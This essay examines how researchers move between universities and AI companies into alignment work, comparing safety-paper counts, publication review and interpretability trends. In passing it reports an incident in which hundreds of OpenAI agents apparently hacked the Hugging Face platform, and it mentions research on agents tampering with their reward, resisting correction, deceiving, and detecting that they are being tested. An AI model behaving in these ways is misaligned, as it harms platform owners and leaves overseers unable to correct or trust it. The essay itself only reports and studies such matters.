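Alex Irpan entered safety research through an internal transfer, but companies also transfer people out of it. In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, as head of Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. It assigned him to work on AI reasoning, which was at least closer to capabilities research. OpenAI didn't announce the change, and the reassignment doesn't show that Madry had become less worried about AI.

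His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also left the role but apparently by choice. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. He had spent years in management and wanted to build things again. John Schulman gave much the same reason for joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Wanting hands-on work helped move Quiñonero Candela out of a safety job and Schulman further into one, so it can't be what draws researchers to alignment in particular.

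Two heads of the same safety team moved to other work. One seems to have been reassigned and the other seems to have wanted to move, but employment records would not show that difference. A researcher studying motives would need to ask both of them, and allow for the fact that people rarely like to admit a boss moved them.

Some reorganisations change people's jobs more than others. When OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, even the leader, Joshua Achiam, moved to a new job as "chief futurist", according to Platformer. The July 2026 merger of OpenAI's safety and research groups may have changed less. Stan reports that it was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

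A researcher who tested models for deception could have kept doing so under a new boss after the merger, perhaps with better access to the researchers training those models. The merger could also have made it easier for managers to move safety staff onto urgent product work. To find out which happened, we'd have to see what individual employees worked on before and after it.

Managers can also weaken a team without reassigning anyone. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised it. So even when a company has enormous computing power, its researchers may not get enough for their work.

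Researchers' moves within companies are harder to interpret than those of tenured professors, who choose their own topics, because managers can reassign employees. If 20 employees choose to transfer into a company's safety teams in a year and managers move 15 others out, the teams grow by only five people. Their growth would greatly understate how many people wanted to join.

### The pull of frontier models

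David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they need a company job to work on the best models, and that to some of them, work without model access "feels" less relevant. The second concern is slightly different from being unable to do the work, because a student may have a good experiment to run on a small model and still worry that nobody will care about the result.

How much access a researcher needs depends on the experiment. Anyone who can pay for a company's API, a service for sending requests to a model over the internet, can test how the model responds. But the company keeps the model, so outsiders can't examine its internal workings or retrain it freely. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* notes that this limits the research academics can do. Academics can study openly released models in detail, but the results may not apply to the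 most capable systems.

If access is an important reason for joining companies, researchers who study models' internal workings should be more likely to join than those who only need an API. Better access for outsiders should also reduce the number who leave universities. Both predictions are hard to check. A company that gives academics more access may also be recruiting at the same time, and a professor who tries an advanced model through a grant may like it enough to take a job at the company that made it.

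If company employees turn out to have little more access than academics, expecting access may have influenced them more than the access itself. A new employee might not discover the limits until months after accepting the job, when she also has a salary and shares to consider. Her decision to stay would be weak evidence that access was her motive.

Conditions in company jobs have also changed. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began tightening restrictions on what staff could publish around 2022. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but thought that would be harder now. Company safety teams have kept growing despite these changes, which suggests that many of the researchers who join them don't value open publication above everything else. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment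 science team was tripling in size every year.

That growth suggests that many researchers will accept limits on publication in return for pay, model access or the chance to influence a company. It may also reflect the number of jobs companies created. Anthropic could triple the team by creating and filling three times as many jobs, even if a larger share of researchers turned down its offers than before. Figures on rejected job offers would help separate the two explanations.

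Researchers can also get model access outside companies. The UK AI Security Institute advertises priority access to top models and has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who leaves a company for the institute may give up shares but keep some access to frontier models, so these recruits may still care a great deal about access.

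Joe Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to the nonprofit METR is similar, since METR's staff also need some access to the systems they evaluate. Benton cited METR's investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible, so he left a company where he had access and began trying to get more of it for the public.

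Benton doesn't say in his post how much the move cost him. Kidd believed that METR paid more than $300,000 for most roles, so Benton may have taken a smaller pay cut than someone joining a typical nonprofit, though METR, as a nonprofit, couldn't offer him shares. He left even though working at a company gave him access to a frontier model.

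## Whether the two groups work on different alignment problems

If academic and industry researchers want different things from alignment, we might expect them to work on different problems. Several studies sort safety papers by topic, and a few also record who wrote them. These studies include papers by people who have always worked on safety, so they are better evidence about the field as a whole than about the researchers who moved into it.

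### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation, and it assigns each paper to one category.

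| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even of work that people struggle to check | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a network's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a system reliable on strange or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
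| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a system's tendency to gather resources and influence | 3 |
| Honesty | Get models to report accurately what they have learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that come with stronger guarantees than today's | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build simple models with a known fault, such as deception, and study them | 1 |
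| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also asked how each topic would benefit a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and products. Human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Work to prevent power-seeking could make a product less valuable, since customers may want an agent that pursues a goal persistently. Research on model organisms could hurt a company in court by showing that it knew how its products might be unsafe.

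The topics with the clearest commercial benefits got the most papers. But Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of employees and leaders out of their analysis, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Someone who fears losing control of AI and someone who wants a better chatbot could both choose to work on human feedback, so we can't infer researchers' motives from the commercial benefits of their topics.

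The zeros can also be misleading, because the count left out some relevant work and companies' priorities can change within a couple of years. DeepMind had published research on cooperation between AI agents, but it was excluded for reasons such as a first author from elsewhere or a title without the right keywords. None of the 80 papers was mainly about control, but Anthropic's later advert for alignment researchers lists control among the team's fields.

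### Companies and universities side by side

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the sectors. It covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with an author at one of five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search and then a language model identified 795 university papers and 383 company papers on safety and reliability.

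Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among them. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduces the totals to 438 for the universities and 255 for the companies. By this count, safety made up about 12 percent of the universities' generative AI research and 16 or 17 percent of the companies'.

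A language model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories. Company research concentrated on two, alignment and testing. "Alignment" here includes making a model helpful as well as stopping it from deceiving people. University researchers gave far more attention to ethics and bias, such as whether a model's errors depend on a person's race or income.

Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. This may be too strong, because their chart of paper counts omits any category in which an institution has fewer than ten papers. They also find that the companies' lead in safety research is mostly in citations and, except for Google DeepMind, largely disappears when papers are counted instead. Citations measure influence and are a poor guide to what researchers chose to work on.

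A separate keyword search looked for papers about risky uses of AI among all the generative AI papers, whether or not they were about safety. These are some of the results, with credit divided among institutions and each count also shown as a share of the sector's generative AI papers:

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
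| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Strauss and colleagues report that such subjects make up 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers, and conclude that companies neglect the harms of products already in use. Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap, since the figures without them are about 3.2 percent for universities and 3.5 percent for companies. Some of the medical papers probably exist because three of the six universities have medical schools, not because academics care more about harm. The share of papers on hallucinations and coding errors was twice as large at the companies as at the universities, perhaps because customers complain about these problems.

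*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a later, peer-reviewed version based on the same papers, so this comparison still ends in March 2025.

### How the definition of safety changes the result

The sectors differ most clearly in their work on ethics and bias, but only if those papers count as safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) treats safety and ethics as separate fields. It classifies 2,182 of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety papers. Only 11 percent of these mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Silva objects to the division, arguing that a field that leaves out racism has a poor claim to protect humanity. But the division is useful for comparing people who do alignment research in the narrow sense, and it removes much of the apparent difference between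 universities and industry.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a much broader definition. It reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers (coincidentally the same number as the company papers above) from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors and unusual values in data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward or resisting correction. A professor could therefore contribute to this literature by studying wrongly labelled training images, without having thought about AI escaping human control.

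Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded where authors worked but didn't compare the sectors. Their search also favoured academics, because it relied on databases of peer-reviewed work, while companies post a lot of research on their own websites. They planned to release the annotated list of papers, which would let someone else make the comparison.

The newest large count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers three of the biggest machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers as safety research, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure leaves out one conference that hadn't yet taken place.

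The post doesn't split topics by sector, but few of these papers came from the leading companies. Google DeepMind led 42, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic led more than that, so the three together led at most about 5 percent. We can therefore set the whole collection beside the 80 company papers for a rough comparison:

| Topic | Three companies, 2022 to July 2024 | Conferences, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
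| Training on human feedback and related oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness, attacks and tests for dangerous abilities | 24% | 27% |
| Everything else | 14% | 18% |

The first row combines the conference headings "alignment training" and "scalable oversight" (supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check). The third row combines "adversarial robustness", "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and "dangerous capability evals".

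These proportions are closer than talk of separate company and academic agendas suggests. Only the first row differs much, and moving ten of the 80 company papers to another heading would close that gap. The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. Three-quarters of the conference papers date from 2025 and 2026, after the company count ended. Some of their authors work for companies outside the leading three, and two sets of people chose the headings. A broad heading can also hide a real difference, since work on a small open model and work on a frontier model can both count as interpretability.

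### Why companies and universities might choose different topics

Better access to models gives company researchers an obvious reason to choose different problems, but it doesn't explain why they publish so little about misinformation. Companies have records of what people ask chatbots and how the chatbots answer, so they should find misinformation easier to study than universities do. Yet universities published nearly three times as large a share. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies keep such data private because of lawsuits and competitors. If so, company researchers have the data but can't use it in published work.

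Access to computing power is a somewhat better explanation for who works on interpretability. Delaney and colleagues think the subject suits universities because researchers can make progress without the largest models and easily turn the results into papers. That would help explain why it is popular in both sectors, even though academics have so little computing power.

Universities also have an advantage in research on people. Bo and colleagues interviewed safety and ethics researchers, and some at companies and nonprofits said the lack of a formal ethics review process made experiments with human subjects harder. One manager at a nonprofit paid for student fellowships at universities so that the work could happen there. If academics publish more on how chatbots affect their users, it may be because their universities have ethics boards.

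High costs push academics the other way. One researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study, while another interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The second interviewee also described a colleague who did large studies with people and just wanted to return to benchmarks, which could give a good result within a few months. A professor who needs publications may therefore end up doing the same kind of automated testing as a company team.

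Donors interested in AI safety probably steer a shrinking share of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, far more than any other philanthropic funder. But the share of safety papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth came from people without such links. Ordinary science agencies and university departments may influence what those people study, but the count doesn't track them.

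Beliefs about AI could also affect which problems researchers choose. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about extinction leads researchers to treat the model as the source of danger and so neglect the products built on it. In their account, this view spread through the companies and later reached academia through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If they are right, academic and industry researchers who share this concern should choose similar problems, and the difference in topics between the sectors would result more from how many such researchers each has than from the sector they work in.

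### Company review before publication

A company can also affect which topics it publishes on by blocking papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that expecting a refusal affected which projects people chose. He called the review process an "enormous apparatus" and said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

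Selective publication could greatly skew a count of papers. Suppose a university and a company each start 100 projects, 50 on training methods and 50 on harms from products. The university publishes everything. The company approves 80 percent of the papers on training methods but only 20 percent of those on harms, so it publishes 40 and 10. Training methods then make up half of the university's papers and 80 percent of the company's, even though both did the same mix of work.

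Suppose the company's researchers learn what to expect, and 20 of the projects on harms switch to training methods. The company now starts 70 projects on training methods and publishes 56, and starts 30 on harms and publishes 6, so training methods make up 90 percent of its papers. Part of the difference from the university is a real difference in the work being done, though the researchers at both wanted to study the same things. Some researchers would rather change employers than adapt, as Nicholas Carlini did when he left DeepMind over its publication rules.

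The evidence about review is thin. It comes mainly from former employees, who may have grievances, and Transformer's source was anonymous. Strauss and colleagues found that public research from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a news report that the drop may have been deliberate, for competitive reasons. They add that the company was turning from pure research towards its Gemini products, which could have reduced the number of papers even if review had not become stricter.

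In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke reports complaints from DeepMind safety researchers that it is harder for them to get resources or permission to publish. Finke also found that safety's share of posts on Anthropic's main research page fell over time, but commenters pointed out that he hadn't included the separate alignment blog where the company puts many of its safety posts. They also noted that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of public research is weak evidence of its share of all research.

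Companies can have good reasons to keep safety research private. A paper on how to defend a model may help attackers get around the defence, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more robustness research than their ten papers suggest. A method that makes models safer may also make them more capable, which would give a company reason to hide it from competitors. Some research also stays private because the researchers don't want to write a paper.

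### Interpretability in both sectors

Interpretability makes up about a quarter of the papers in both collections compared above, and people from both sectors often work on it together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern University and several independent organisations. They could agree on a list of open problems while having very different reasons for working on them.

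Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's joke about advisers, grants and free pizza describes some of academics' reasons for taking up the subject. According to Transformer, as the subject became popular, some language researchers complained that newcomers ignored mainstream academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods.

A company may value interpretability for other reasons. Delaney and colleagues think that impressive interpretability work helps with hiring, because technical people can recognise its quality even if customers never notice it. It could also help a company comply with rules that require explainable decisions, or design better models. But these benefits would apply to every leading company, and in one passage the researchers attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic (their full count is 19). They suggest that Anthropic's own history and values may explain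 its large share better than general commercial incentives do.

Anthropic's lead depends partly on what counts as a paper. In a LessWrong discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a co-author explained that they had included Anthropic's "Circuits Updates" because the company's website called it a paper, even though DeepMind might have a stricter standard. Still, the gap between companies is too large to treat "industry" as a single group. An interpretability researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic may have chosen that company's research, and might have stayed if the only offer had come from a company that did little interpretability work.

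Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the leaders of Anthropic and to grant-makers associated with them. If he is right, academics and company researchers both work on interpretability because the same few people influence both groups. His explanation is hard to test, since those people may have backed interpretability because many researchers already found it promising.

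The training programme MATS deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability projects in its early 2025 round, which supported about 80 people, and increased the proportion on evaluations, oversight and control. Some participants may have ended up on a topic because it had places, but their later papers would look like evidence of their interests.

Company researchers mostly cite results as their reason for cutting back. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025 he had given that up, according to the notes to an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He thought detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would still help, if researchers combined it with other methods. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that models are too messy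 for anyone to give the robust guarantees some people want.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team explains that it now picks problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and checks its progress on measurable tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites a study by Anthropic, a competitor, of whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic found that a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

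We would expect this change from people who want to reduce risk and have learned that one approach works less well than they hoped. A company would also want it, since methods that work on today's models are more useful to it than a complete theory that may never arrive. The team urged academics as well as industry researchers to make the same change, and whether academics do so could help show their motives. A professor who took up interpretability to reduce risk has a reason to follow Nanda's advice, while one who took it up because students wanted an adviser has a reason to continue as long as the students keep coming.

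### What the counts leave out

What counts as alignment research changes over time. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method stopped being a safety topic and became a standard part of machine learning. A researcher who did the same work in both years could count as an alignment researcher in 2021 but not in 2025. A study that classified both years' papers by their methods could make the opposite mistake and count many people as new alignment researchers when they only wanted to build better chatbots.

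Comparing the two groups depends as much on how papers are assigned to them as on what the papers are about. Google DeepMind led 42 of the conference safety papers but had at least one author on 107. Many of the other 65 presumably came from students or trainees whom its staff advised. Counting only the papers it led leaves out that influence, but counting all 107 treats student projects as company research.

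People with two employers are even harder to classify. Strauss and colleagues gave each author one affiliation and preferred the institutions in their sample. Roger Grosse is affiliated with Anthropic, one of the five companies in the sample, and with Toronto, which isn't one of the six universities. If he listed both on a paper, he would count as an industry researcher under this rule. A professor at a university in the sample who also worked at Anthropic could be placed in either group.

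Such people are rare but unusually well connected. *What holds AI safety together?* maps who wrote with whom on 200 prominent safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than 10 percent of the 1,815 authors had more than one affiliation across these papers, but they made up over 60 percent of the authors who most often linked otherwise distant researchers. Most had changed sector in mid-career rather than going straight from graduate school to a company or nonprofit. The three leading companies produced the most papers but worked with outsiders less than universities did.

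The social scientists who made the map chose the papers by hand from reading lists and from searches of forums and social media, so it shows what people in the field consider important. One commenter suspected that training programmes make universities look more central than they are, because they borrow mentors from other institutions. The map's makers replied that participants might also list the university where they are studying. The sectors are also separated in AI research more broadly. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that academics and industry researchers write AI preprints together much less often than they would if authors chose their partners at random.

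The company researchers who still publish may not be typical of their colleagues. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. It suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, counting papers would make the sectors look more alike than they are.

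### The same researchers before and after

Following individual researchers who move into alignment avoids some of these problems, because we can compare their new research with their old. If they bring familiar methods with them, their new papers should resemble their earlier ones, but if they take up an employer's agenda, their work should become more like that of their new colleagues.

Grosse mostly did the first. On his home page, he describes his earlier research as an attempt to understand how neural networks change during training, and to use that understanding to train them faster, judge their uncertainty and choose their settings automatically. At Anthropic he works on training data attribution, which means finding the examples in a model's training data that led it to behave in a certain way. Both depend on knowing how training shapes a network, which he once used to improve networks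 and now uses to explain their surprising answers.

Some of his other current interests are further from his old ones, such as how to assure the safety of a system capable of strategic deception and how to get reliable information from a model that nobody fully trusts. These resemble the questions about control in Anthropic's advert. But by 2021, about two years before he joined the company, he already planned to apply his group's expertise to safety, so his general direction can't have come from Anthropic. His papers from those two years would be the best evidence of which questions he brought with him.

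Sam Bowman's change of subject is harder to separate from his employer's influence. In 2022 he was lead author of a paper on scalable oversight, which Delaney and colleagues cite to explain the problem. The subject is close to his earlier work on language models, which also involved judging a model's answers, but it covers cases where the people judging know less than the model. Scalable oversight also falls under human feedback, the companies' most common topic. Bowman spent that year working at Anthropic and setting up his alignment group at NYU, so his employer and his subject changed at nearly the same time.

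Alex Irpan moved into alignment while staying at the same company. He planned to start with projects that used his robotics skills, and he had long been interested in how agents choose actions, which suggests that he kept using his old methods. But he announced that plan when he moved, and managers or early results may have led him to other work. Even if he was just following DeepMind's safety agenda, he could appear to be pursuing his old interests, because DeepMind's researchers have long studied agents too.

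Two of the three came from universities and one from a company, and by their own descriptions all three had skills that suited their new subject. This is weak evidence against the idea that academics bring their own problems and industry researchers accept whatever a manager gives them. It is weak because all three were established researchers with some say in what they did next. A junior engineer who joins one of Anthropic's large team projects probably has much less say.

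Even a perfect record of the papers someone writes at a company could mislead, because companies hire people whose research already fits. Suppose we score how closely a researcher's papers resemble a company's earlier safety papers, from 0 to 100. If a professor scores 30 before joining and 70 afterwards, she probably took up the company's agenda. If she scores 65 before and 70 afterwards, the company probably hired her for work she was already doing. Her new papers score 70 in both cases, so we couldn't tell from them alone whether she had changed her research.
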